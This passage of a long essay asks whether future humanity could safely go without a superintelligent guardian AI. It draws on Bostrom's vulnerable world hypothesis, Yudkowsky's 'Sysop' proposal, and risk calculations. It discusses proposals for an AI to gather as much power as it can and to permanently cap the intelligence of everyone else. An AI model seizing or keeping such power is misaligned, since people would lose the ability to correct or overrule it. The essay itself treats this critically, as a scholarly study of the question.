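# Can humanity's descendants be trusted without a permanent guardian?

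## What would a guardian do, and what would it mean to do without one?

In writing on the long-term future of humanity, a guardian is an agent that watches everyone able to cause a global catastrophe and can stop them before they act. The usual candidate is an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any person or police force. People who favour a guardian expect technology to give a great many people enormous destructive power, and they doubt that all of them would refrain from using it. A further question is whether the guardian could ever step down because later humans, or posthumans (descendants far more capable than anyone alive now), no longer needed it.

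Suppose a university laboratory publishes a result in virology, and a blogger then explains how anyone with ordinary training in biology can use it to make a pathogen that would kill billions. Nearly everyone with that training would be horrified, but everybody's survival would depend on the few who were not. Nick Bostrom works through several cases of this kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In one, the weapon is harder to make, taking five semi-skilled people a year, but a single release of the biological agent still kills billions. Even then, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years unless the world changed how it polices and governs itself.

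### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. To show that luck has played a part, he imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. Any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city, and no government could have collected all the glass and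 batteries. Even experts are poor at predicting such things. Michael Nielsen recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off.

The hypothesis itself is conditional. If technology keeps developing, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has by then moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means by this a world with three features:

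1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do what more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, above all where vital security interests are involved.
3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

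Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, so it can fall short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He adds that the hypothesis gives a reason for drastic protection roughly in proportion to its probability.

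### Many empowered individuals, or a few powerful states

An empowered actor is any person or group able to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the few actors who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. A less destructive technology must be easier to use to pose the same risk. If an amateur can build a bomb that ruins one city, devastation takes hundreds of separate attackers, who need not know of one another, whereas a single group could cause it with a sufficiently deadly and contagious pathogen.

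In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, typically states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it, even if none of them are fanatics. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so neither side can count on being able to retaliate. Whoever strikes first survives relatively unharmed, and the other side is destroyed. Two ordinary governments could end up at war because each fears the other will attack first. If only one in a million actors would choose a first strike, a handful of nuclear powers would be little cause for worry, but nearly all of them would have reason to fear being struck first.

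A guardian would have to watch almost everyone to guard against home-made pathogens. It would need to watch only a few governments to prevent a first strike, but it would have to be able to overrule the strongest powers on Earth.

Bostrom's two remaining types matter less to the question of a guardian, but they show that good intentions sometimes do little to prevent disaster. In Type-2b, many people each do slight damage for everyday reasons, as with greenhouse gases, and the combined damage is devastating. In Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk and causes a disaster by accident. Before the first nuclear test, physicists at Los Alamos had to calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not. In 1954 their successors predicted that a thermonuclear device would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

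### Who belongs to the apocalyptic residual?

Bostrom's argument for the residual is mostly statistical. For any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it, out of hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity about what would happen. If enough people have the means, some of that fraction will have them too. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which in a population of eight billion is more than 8,000 people. Nobody has measured this figure. He cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would, he thinks, probably have used them. These examples are fair evidence that some organised groups want to kill on a very large scale, but weaker evidence that they want civilization to end.

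*Who would destroy the world?* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2016) lists apocalyptic terrorists who believe that the world must perish to be saved, future ecoterrorists who believe that human extinction would rescue the biosphere, and lone killers who want to take as many people with them as they can. It also lists some negative utilitarians, who hold that only reducing suffering matters and might conclude that a world without people would be better. The last entry is machine superintelligence, which is a problem for any proposal to appoint one as guardian.

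The essay *who shapes global risk* describes Torres's thought experiment about a button that would instantly kill every human being. Apocalyptic agents are those who would press it. This test would narrow the set of people to worry about, because most conventional terrorists would not press the button. A rebel who fights to free his country has no use for a weapon that kills his countrymen.

The button is too narrow a measure of the danger, though. The chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims that a dangerous agent might have: to kill a large part of humanity, to destroy civilization, to set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and to cause extinction. Only someone with the last aim would plainly press the button, but achieving any of the others could pass Bostrom's threshold. If one bomb can destroy a city, a few hundred attackers would together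 cause a catastrophe on that scale, even if each wanted to destroy only one city. The number of dangerous people therefore depends on the weapon as well as on human character. It can also rise after the first attack because, as Bostrom notes, people are more likely to choose an act once it has become a familiar possibility.

### Prevented or trustworthy

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world stable. People could restrict technological development. They could change motives so that no large population had the usual human range of them. States could develop policing effective enough to intercept anyone preparing an act of mass destruction. The world could also create global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons to defect. He expects the first two to offer limited protection, and concludes that policing and governance together would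 stabilise most vulnerabilities.

A guardian AI would combine that policing and governance in one agent. In the intensive surveillance Bostrom describes, human officers still review what the algorithms flag. The argument for handing the whole task to an AI is that no human organisation could foresee every threat and watch the entire world without a lapse, and a single lapse might be catastrophic.

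Such a guardian would stop anyone from carrying out a catastrophic act, but some people might still be willing to commit one. Two technicians could work at the same bench for forty years under the guardian's watch. One would never release a pathogen, even if nobody were watching. The other would have released one in her first week if the guardian had not been there to stop her. Neither would have harmed anyone, so their records would be identical, but the second technician would become dangerous once the guardian left.

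Only the first technician is trustworthy in the sense that matters here, because her own motives and judgement reliably keep her from catastrophic acts when no one is there to prevent them. A third colleague, who refrains because he expects to be caught, is not trustworthy in this sense either. No one has to physically stop him, but he would no longer hold back if the guardian were gone.

The definition should cover judgement as well as motive, because well-meaning people can do terrible things by mistake. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment and kept the weapons in production. Whether or not his decision was right, he was not part of the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom connects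 such cases with what he and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse. When many people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone, even a very unwise act becomes likely, because one person with bad enough judgement can carry it out. Kind people with erratic judgement would therefore still have reason to want a guardian if each of them knew how to cause a pandemic.

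### Three ways a guardian could become unnecessary

One possibility is that everyone becomes trustworthy. Later generations might still know how to make the pathogen and have the equipment at home, but none of them would make it. This would require changing people's motives and judgement so thoroughly that no empowered actor belongs to the residual or causes the same destruction by mistake. Bostrom doubts that anyone could reduce the residual to zero without re-engineering human nature across the whole world. Distant descendants might be able to do this.

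Alternatively, a group of enhanced descendants could take over the AI guardian's work of watching and intercepting. The AI could then retire, but the guarding would continue, and the people under guard might be no more trustworthy than before. Fewer people would need to be trustworthy beyond doubt, since only the overseers would have to meet that standard, but those few would have far more power.

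The world could also become safe with nobody overseeing it. Bostrom says vulnerabilities can open and close. A vulnerability to easily made nuclear weapons would close once people could, at reasonable cost, keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or once they had lost the ability to make the bombs. For some weapons no defence may be possible, in which case the world stays vulnerable permanently. Nielsen offers a rough converse of the vulnerable world, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He regards the two as ends of a continuum, and says a civilization's place on it depends on more than physics because the harm a technology can do depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less of a threat to a city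 with fire-retardant materials, a fire brigade and building laws, and how deadly a pathogen is depends on the immune systems of its hosts.

This last kind of safety does not depend on anyone being trustworthy. Some people alive today would surely set off a nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery if they could. Physics happens to make such a bomb impossible, so their harmlessness is no credit to them. If good enough defences closed every other vulnerability too, the guardian could leave even if the apocalyptic residual were as large as ever. Humanity's descendants would be safe, but nobody would have learned whether they deserved trust, and a single new discovery could make the question urgent again.

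### What counts as ongoing and external oversight

Doing without a guardian, human or artificial, means having no oversight that is both ongoing and external. Oversight is ongoing as long as something is ready to intervene, even if it rarely does. Bostrom discusses a surveillance system that a society builds in advance and keeps largely on standby. People living under it would still have a guardian. An upbringing or a medical treatment that changes someone's character and then ends is not ongoing, even if its effects last for life.

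Oversight is external when the watcher is not among those watched, regardless of where the monitoring device is. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear and that reports suspicious behaviour to a monitoring station. Although the device is on the wearer's neck, the oversight is external because other people decide what counts as suspicious and how to respond.

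The device could instead be a monitor in each person's brain that recognises the intention to cause mass death and blocks it, without sending a signal to any station. The God Machine of the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson would do much the same from outside. Whether the guardian has then gone, leaving people to restrain themselves as they do when conscience holds them back, depends largely on who controls the monitors. If a central authority can rewrite their rules, they are a less visible form of the freedom tag. If nobody can rewrite or remove them, the authority has gone but its orders remain in force, and a device still stops anyone who would otherwise kill billions. That is closer to giving each person a copy of the guardian than to having a trustworthy population.

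The hard case is a monitor that its carriers can switch off whenever they like. Someone who keeps it on because she never wants to act on a murderous impulse is using it as another person might use a drug to stay sober, and it seems right to count her restraint as her own. But a member of the apocalyptic residual would switch it off, so the monitor protects the world only to the extent that its carriers already want to be harmless.

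## Why might a guardian never be able to leave?

A guardian could never leave if the danger returned whenever it went. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) made the best-developed case that the danger would return. The work is about how to build an AI that would help people and not harm them. In a short interlude, he considers what such an AI would do with the world once it was far more intelligent than any human. His argument does not rely on poverty, hatred or early death to make people dangerous, and it applies even to a future in which everyone is free, immortal and rich.

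### From Transition Guide to Sysop

Yudkowsky calls the first such AI the Transition Guide. It begins as a program built to improve its own design, becomes superintelligent, acquires tools such as nanotechnology, and brings humanity through the upheaval that follows. Yudkowsky thinks the Guide will probably build, or turn itself into, something permanent, which he calls the Sysop, short for system operator. An AI of this kind might instead retire once its work is done, as the temporary "AI Nanny" proposed by the researcher Ben Goertzel would.

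Yudkowsky describes the Sysop as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". It would act as the operating system for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all the space that people inhabit. A computer program saves a file by sending a request to the operating system, which carries it out or rejects it. People would use physical matter in much the same way, by making requests to the Sysop. They could ask for almost anything, including to become superintelligent. The Sysop would refuse only requests that broke a few rules, such as requests to kill someone, take more than one's share of the Solar System's resources, or upgrade a person against her will.

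Someone who hated interference might never notice the guardian. He could do as he liked with his own matter, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, he would get an error message. Yudkowsky admits that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but he uses it to argue that an all-powerful guardian need not meddle.

The Sysop would have to stay because of what might happen if many powerful civilizations ran their own affairs. It would not be needed to make up for people's lack of intelligence, since it would make them superintelligent on request.

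### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky starts with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people have given up their bodies and live as software in "polises". A polis is perhaps a few metres across and holds trillions of minds or more. He admires the book but complains that Egan never explains why everyone has become peaceful. One aggressor is enough to start a war, and in the twentieth century weapons improved faster than defences. No existing shield can withstand a direct hit from a nuclear bomb.

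Yudkowsky then supposes that each new AI, as it passes the human level, becomes the operating system of its own polis, so that everyone can choose which morality to live under. Of the first fourteen AIs in his sequence, twelve are good and two are evil "solipsists" that apparently keep to themselves. The fifteenth and last is an evil aggressor, which consumes everyone in the Solar System who is not already behind the impregnable defences of another superintelligence. He argues that if new AIs keep appearing, one will eventually be an aggressor, just as anyone who keeps turning over cards will eventually reach the ace of spades.

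A guardian might never be able to leave even if aggressors are rare and, unlike in evolutionary arguments for a single world authority, competition does not favour them. Suppose that one new civilization in a thousand is an aggressor that could destroy the rest. The chance that all of the first hundred are harmless is about 90 per cent, but for the first five thousand it is less than 1 per cent. If people go on founding civilizations for millions of years, an aggressor is likely to appear even if civilizations behave well on average.

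The comparison with cards holds only if an aggressor is certain to turn up eventually, as the ace of spades is in a full pack. Whether one ever appears among new civilizations depends on who founds them and how carefully, and Yudkowsky gives no estimate of the odds. If founders kept getting more careful, and the chance of an aggressor shrank fast enough from each civilization to the next, there might never be one. Somebody could also prevent one by inspecting every new AI before it started up, but the inspections would have to continue for as long as anyone was founding civilizations, so the inspector would be a sort of guardian.

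### The society that tortures its members

Suppose instead that every polis has defences that nothing can break, so aggressors can't reach anyone outside their own polis. It seems the guardian could then leave, because the world would be safe even if nobody were trustworthy.

Yudkowsky thinks this creates an even worse moral problem. A ruling class behind one of those walls could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them. He calls such a place a "hell polis". Nobody could rescue the victims, because by hypothesis nobody can break the defences.

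The Sysop avoids this problem by being inside the walls before they go up. A polis might have its own laws and what looked like its own operating system, but this would be a "skin" running on top of the Sysop. If somebody wrote a skin that let its owner create and abuse a conscious being, the Sysop would step in. Yudkowsky expects it to stay present even on an Earth left to people who chose to remain biological. It would stop them from founding a hell polis, or from making an AI on a home computer to torment it.

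This seems to me a stronger argument for permanence than the deck of cards. If attack beats defence, a guardian that had left might come back to deal with an aggressor, provided it noticed in time. But if defence is perfect, the guardian could never intervene in a society that built its defences after the guardian left, so a mistaken decision to leave might be impossible to correct.

The argument also requires much more than protection from home-made pathogens. A hell polis need not threaten anyone outside it, and the rest of civilization could flourish alongside one for billions of years. If the guardian's job includes preventing such places, people could do without a guardian only if they could be trusted to avoid private cruelty as well as mass destruction. Until then, the guardian would have to know what was happening on every computer able to hold a mind. Some people will find that unacceptable.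 They can still accept the deck-of-cards argument, but it gives them little reason to keep a guardian once everyone has perfect defences.

### Attack, defence and the cases in between

Taken together, Yudkowsky's arguments imply that independence among civilizations ends badly whether attack or defence wins at the limit of technology, unless something underneath them all can restrain each one. He does not claim to know which would win. If attack does, one aggressor eventually destroys the others. If defence does, sooner or later some society tortures its members and nobody can stop it.

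There are cases between these two, because whether an attack succeeds usually depends on how much force each side has. Suppose that one civilization cannot break through another's defences but a hundred acting together can. A lone aggressor would then face a hundred defenders, and the same hundred could stop a society of torturers if they found out about it and cared enough to act. The civilizations would still be overseeing one another, and they might fail to agree or fail to see what was happening inside a well-defended society. But a single AI in charge of all matter would no longer be the only possible answer to both problems.

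Yudkowsky treats the Sysop as a means to an end. He thinks an AI should set one up only because of the results it predicts, and that the programmers should not make that choice in advance. If someone showed that neither the deck-of-cards problem nor the hell polis existed, or that a Sysop would not help with them, he would lose his reason for wanting one.

He also lists claims that, if true, would require many independent civilizations instead. These include that no single entity can be trusted with power, that it is unsafe to risk everything on one system, and that people who simply hate Sysops would suffer more frustration than people in hell polises. He calls every claim on the list factual. That is fair for these three, but the list also includes the claim that imposing any one underlying moral rule is morally unacceptable, which evidence alone could not settle.

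A Sysop that followed this reasoning would have to stand down once both problems had gone, so Yudkowsky's case does not strictly make the guardian permanent. But that condition is very hard to meet, because somebody would have to show that no future civilization would become an aggressor or a hell polis.

### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky soon thought poorly of his early work. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says that his younger self did not get the theory right on the first try, "not even close", though he could see the foundations of his newer plan in it. He sees an advantage in the newer plan because humanity never turns its destiny over to an external god, even a humane one, but he would still prefer such a god to everyone being dead. He later advised readers on his homepage to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person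 with the same name.

Commenters in *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a forum discussion of whether the 2001 text was still worth reading, say Yudkowsky insisted it was obsolete, but one adds that several people at his institute thought it made important points found nowhere else. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blogger's recollection of a talk Yudkowsky gave to five people in about 2001, contrasts his proposal for a global Sysop with his present call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

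His change of mind matters a lot to anyone thinking of building a Sysop, but less to the two arguments, which concern what independent civilizations would do. A hell polis is no less likely just because his theory of how to make an AI friendly was mistaken.

The deck-of-cards problem came back almost immediately as an objection to the newer plan, under which the AI would shut itself down if it could not reliably work out what humanity wanted. In *SIAI CV critique*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard asks how this would prevent other people from creating superintelligent minds by other methods. It would not, and somebody else would build one. A ban on superintelligence is meant to stop everyone from building it, but somebody would have to enforce the ban everywhere for as long as people knew how.

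### Removing every risk in advance

A shorter argument for a permanent guardian relies on precaution. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He has argued that people cannot deal with such risks by trial and error, because they would have no chance to learn from the error. He asks people to be willing to make moral and economic sacrifices to prevent these disasters. Advocates of a guardian AI can turn this into a stricter rule, that people must remove every existential risk completely and before it arises, whatever the sacrifice.

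No ordinary human organisation could meet that standard, so a superintelligence would have to prepare defences against dangerous technologies before anyone invented them. An enhanced human police force might be able to do this too, but it would come too late. Since new dangers would keep appearing, the AI would have to run continually. It would also have to stay stronger than anything that might oppose it, so it would permanently limit the intelligence of every other being, including humans.

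A superintelligence with authority over the whole world is itself an existential risk. Yudkowsky classes AI as one under Bostrom's definition, and notes that Bostrom placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth when he ranked eleven possible sudden extinction disasters by probability. If people must remove every existential risk completely, they must not build a guardian unless they are certain that it will never fail. Going without one would also break this rule, because it would leave all the other risks in place, so the rule cannot be a reason for choosing the guardian.

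Advocates can reply that engineers must first solve alignment, which means making an AI's aims match those of the people it serves. That condition is sensible, but the rule requires certainty that it has been met, and nobody could be certain of that for a machine meant to run forever.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how someone who regards all existential risks as equally unacceptable can choose badly. One option is a 95 per cent chance of running a 90 per cent risk, with a supposed 5 per cent chance of avoiding risk altogether. The other is a definite 20 per cent risk. The first option carries an 85.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, more than four times that of the second, but it may look better because it offers some hope of perfect safety. A guardian that promises to remove every risk can be tempting for the same reason.

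"Whatever the cost" is no easier to defend. A permanent ceiling on intelligence would limit what humanity's descendants can become, so it could count as the second kind of catastrophe in Bostrom's definition, though it might be so high that nobody below it would feel deprived. If the designers set the ceiling too low, nobody would ever be capable enough to overrule the guardian and raise it.

A more reasonable aim is to keep the total risk, including the risk from the guardian, as low as possible. If civilization would otherwise probably destroy itself within a century, appointing a guardian with a one-in-ten chance of going disastrously wrong might lower the total risk. But suppose the guardian keeps some small chance of failing in each century it remains in power, and people's own chance of causing a catastrophe eventually falls below it. Keeping the guardian would then be the more dangerous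 choice.

How soon that could happen depends partly on how dangerous the guardian is. Yudkowsky sees no good reason for the Transition Guide not to gather as much power as it can, as fast as it can. He thinks humans abuse power because they evolved to, and that other kinds of mind need not do the same. He says his conclusion holds only if humans are the only minds that power can corrupt.

### Protection from outside or from within

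The two arguments from 2001 give a good reason to think that people will need some kind of protection for as long as anyone can found a new civilization or create a new mind. The claim that this protection must come from a separate agent that watches them needs further argument. A town on a flood plain needs protection for as long as the river runs, but it could build its houses on stilts instead of paying a warden to watch the water every night.

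Yudkowsky concludes that a guardian is needed because he imagines a mix of good and evil AIs appearing, with nothing in the AIs themselves to rule out the evil ones. If every mind able to found a civilization were reliably unwilling to attack or torture anyone, and only created successors of the same kind, there would be no evil AIs among them and no polis where people were tortured behind its walls. This may turn out to be impossible. But if a society already lives behind unbreakable walls with no guardian inside, none could get in, so its members' own character is the only protection their victims could have.

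## How trustworthy would people have to be?

If good character were people's only protection against catastrophe, the standard they had to meet would depend on how many of them could cause one and how long they had to go without one. The average person's character would matter much less. If one person can destroy civilization, everyone else's kindness protects people only if it changes what that person does.

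### Why halving the number of dangerous people barely helps

Bostrom calls changing what people want "preference modification", and he thinks it unpromising against weapons that individuals can use. With the worst of these weapons, one willing person anywhere in the world is enough, so reducing the number of such people (the "apocalyptic residual") doesn't help unless it falls to zero. With easily made nuclear bombs, it might take several hundred attackers, but he considers that a very low threshold too.

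He estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk from such weapons by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is so small because nobody knows how destructive the next technology will be. If it lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number that person could kill may be roughly as likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed would then be as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000.

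Bostrom does not show his calculation, but a simple reconstruction gives his figures. Suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere in a range spanning k powers of ten, with each power equally likely, and that the residual (counting only people with the means to attack) also lies within that range. Devastation follows if the residual is at least as large as the number needed. Halving the residual lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 of a power of ten, so the probability of devastation falls by 0.30/k. That is 10 percentage points if k is 3, and 5 if k is 6. These figures match Bostrom's percentages only if devastation was nearly certain before the halving. If its probability was 50 per cent, a fall of 10 points would remove a fifth of the risk.

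His examples imply that k is about 3. He sets the threshold for devastation at 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion deaths. Reaching it would take 1,200 attackers who each killed a million people, 120 who each killed ten million, or one who could kill everybody. Cutting the probability of devastation from near certainty to a half would require shrinking the residual from 1,200 people to about 35. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, it has 8,000 members. If all of them have the weapon, halving their number would not prevent devastation, because 4,000 attackers are more than enough in every case.

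Better motives help more when few people hold the power. If only experts in a particular kind of laboratory could at first use a new biological weapon, Bostrom thinks closer screening of applicants could make a real difference for a few years. A first nuclear strike would be much less of a worry if the rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He also allows that if many people became slightly kinder, society might cooperate better and find it easier to set up strong policing and global governance, though people would then still be relying on a guardian.

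### The reliability each person would need

Suppose N people could each cause a catastrophe alone, and each has a chance p of doing so in any given year, whether from malice or by mistake. If they act independently and N and p stay constant, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in T years is (1 − p)^(NT), which is approximately exp(−NpT) for small p. NpT is roughly the number of catastrophic acts expected in that time, so doubling the number of people increases the risk as much as doubling p.

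For a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, NpT has to stay below about 0.105. If all eight billion people hold the power, each person's yearly chance of committing a catastrophic act, p, must be below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in 760 trillion. If only 100 people hold it, p can be as high as about 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million.

Nobody knows what p is for people today. If one person in a million would use such a weapon during an 80-year life, p would average about 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ per year. That is almost ten million times too high for a world in which everyone has the weapon. Yet a group of 100 people picked at random would already meet the standard for a group of that size, with about a 99 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

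The second result is too optimistic, because the one-in-a-million figure covers only people who want to destroy civilization. Small groups with great power can cause disaster for more ordinary reasons. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war. If the chance was 50 per cent over about forty years, each government had on average nearly a 1 per cent chance per year of starting one. Two governments that had to last 10,000 years would need to reduce that to about one in 190,000 a year. Bostrom also notes that some prominent security scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think nuclear war was always very unlikely. And the two governments were reacting to each other, so their chances of starting a war were not independent. Even so, the Cold War is a reason to doubt that a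 small group would be safe just because none of its members wanted to destroy civilization.

### How many people could soon hold the power?

The physician John Sotos applied the same model to biotechnology in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long civilizations able to communicate between the stars are likely to last. His yearly chance covers every reason someone might trigger the weapon, including hatred, mental illness, gullibility and ineptitude, and he assumes that the first use ends civilization. In the model, half of these civilizations are gone after about 0.7/(Np) years. The chance that a civilization has ended reaches 1 per cent after about a seventieth of that time.

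To see how many people might soon be able to make such a weapon, Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical publications, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found more than 1.5 million authors' names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more publications. He thinks a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the power to end civilization. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using it, civilization would have a 1 per cent chance of ending within ten years and a 50 per cent chance of ending within about 700.

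Sotos imagines a more worrying future in which 200,000 hospitals employ perhaps a million people who routinely program viruses to treat cancer patients. If any of them could adapt a treatment to end civilization, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to be below one in a billion to keep the total risk under 1 per cent over ten years. He calls this "perhaps an impossibility, given human nature".

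These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The PubMed count shows how many people have some relevant skill, and Sotos says far fewer engineer organisms. He assumed the yearly chances rather than measuring them. But he kept the number of empowered people constant, which is optimistic if the technology is spreading. If that number grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival of 600 years drops to about 190.

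Somebody may eventually invent a defence, so Sotos counts only people whom existing defences would not stop. He doubts that this number would stay at zero. If a million different attacks are possible, and each takes a year to counter, people could be in danger for a million years. A cure also has to reach billions of patients before the disease does, and against some attacks no defence may be possible even in principle. He admits that all this is speculative, and he does not know whether anything short of pervasive and perfect surveillance could reduce p, each person's chance of using the weapon, to zero. But civilization can last a very long time without p being zero, so this doubt alone does not show that a guardian is needed.

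### What a clean record can prove

Even people who were reliable enough would find it very hard to show this. Suppose that over n person-years anyone could have caused a catastrophe, and nobody tried. If p, the chance that a given person tries in a given year, had been as high as 3/n, the chance of that record would have been only about 5 per cent. An observer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n, but the record alone does not justify a lower figure.

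For eight billion people, a clean century is 800 billion person-years. It shows that p is probably below one in 267 billion, which is a remarkable record of good behaviour, but people would have to be 2,850 times more reliable than that to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. The gap is just as large for smaller groups:

| People who hold the power | Highest yearly chance allowed for each | What a clean century shows | Shortfall |
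|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9.5 million | below 1 in 3,300 | about 2,850 times |
| 10,000 | 1 in 950 million | below 1 in 330,000 | about 2,850 times |
| 1 million | 1 in 95 billion | below 1 in 33 million | about 2,850 times |
| 8 billion | 1 in 760 trillion | below 1 in 267 billion | about 2,850 times |

The shortfall is the same in every row because a smaller group provides less evidence, but its members can be less trustworthy in the same proportion. After a clean trial of t years, the evidence falls short by a factor of about 28.5 × T/t, whatever N is. People would need a clean record of about 285,000 years to show by good behaviour alone that they had a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

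One way around this is to test many more people than will ever hold the power. Suppose a million people spent a century with a harmless copy of a catastrophic weapon, believing it was real, and none of them used it. That would be enough evidence to trust 100 similar people with a real one for 10,000 years. The million would have to be like the hundred in every way that mattered, including how power affected them, and none of them could suspect that the weapon was fake.

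Another way is to find out why people refrain. An engineer can be confident that a bridge will carry a lorry without watching lorries cross it for thousands of years, because she knows how strong the steel is. Somebody who understood a mind equally well might not need a long record of its behaviour, but nobody understands human minds nearly that well at present.

### When people share a flaw

All these calculations assume that people fail independently. That may not hold for distant descendants, who might share a single design because they grew up with the same enhancements or even started as copies of one mind. A fault in that design would then make many of them fail together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

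Sharing a flaw does not always make people more dangerous. Suppose each of 100 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.5 per cent. If they are so alike that either all act or none do, the chance is 0.1 per cent. When one attacker is enough to cause the catastrophe, the other 99 add little harm by joining in.

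But similarity between people is dangerous if a catastrophe requires many attackers, or if people rely on their neighbours to stop anyone who goes wrong. A thousand copies of one person might all turn murderous at once, which a thousand independent people are very unlikely to do, and nobody would be left to stop them.

It also makes a clean record much less informative. A design might have a flaw that appears only in an unusual circumstance, such as a certain kind of famine or a very persuasive false belief. If that circumstance arises on average once in a thousand years, a century's trial has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, whether the trial includes 100 people or eight billion. Even the larger trial, with its 800 billion person-years, would test only one design for one century. Over 10,000 years, the circumstance is almost certain to arise.

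Ordinary people are not fully independent either. The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković does not estimate how many such people there are. But a brutal government could plausibly make many people more dangerous at the same time, and the basic model leaves this out.

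He also warns that more surveillance and policing could radicalise people, even if the authorities meant well. A guardian might therefore catch some people who would have been harmless if it had never watched them, and their behaviour would make humanity look less trustworthy than it really was.

### Why a small constant risk is not good enough

Lasting 10,000 years is a modest aim for a species that might survive for millions. If the hazard, the chance of catastrophe in each period, stays the same forever, catastrophe is eventually certain, however small the hazard. At 0.1 per cent a century, a civilization has a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million.

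A second civilization might start with a hazard of 1 per cent in its first century, ten times that of the first civilization, but halve it every century after that. The hazards of 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on add up to only 2 per cent, so it has a 98 per cent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Its total risk is higher than the first civilization's for about the first 2,000 years. After that it is lower, and the difference keeps growing.

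Existential security is a state in which the total risk of existential catastrophe over all future time stays low. This requires the hazards of all future periods to add up to a small number, so it is not enough for them to keep falling. If the hazard were 1 per cent in the first century, a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third, and so on, the sum would grow without limit and catastrophe would eventually be certain. Even so, a civilization facing these hazards would have about an 87 per cent chance of being intact after a hundred million years, which might satisfy people who expect the universe to become uninhabitable at some point anyway.

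If the number of people with catastrophic power stays the same, and so do the weapons they can make, no fixed standard of virtue is high enough to let people go without a guardian forever. Each generation would have to be more reliable than the last. If the number of people with such power kept growing, as it would if they went on founding new civilizations, individuals would have to become more reliable even faster.

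### Will the danger fall and stay low?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that many civilizations might pass through a "time of perils", in which they acquire the power to destroy themselves and then either learn to limit its use or perish. Many people who worry about extinction hope that humanity will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries.

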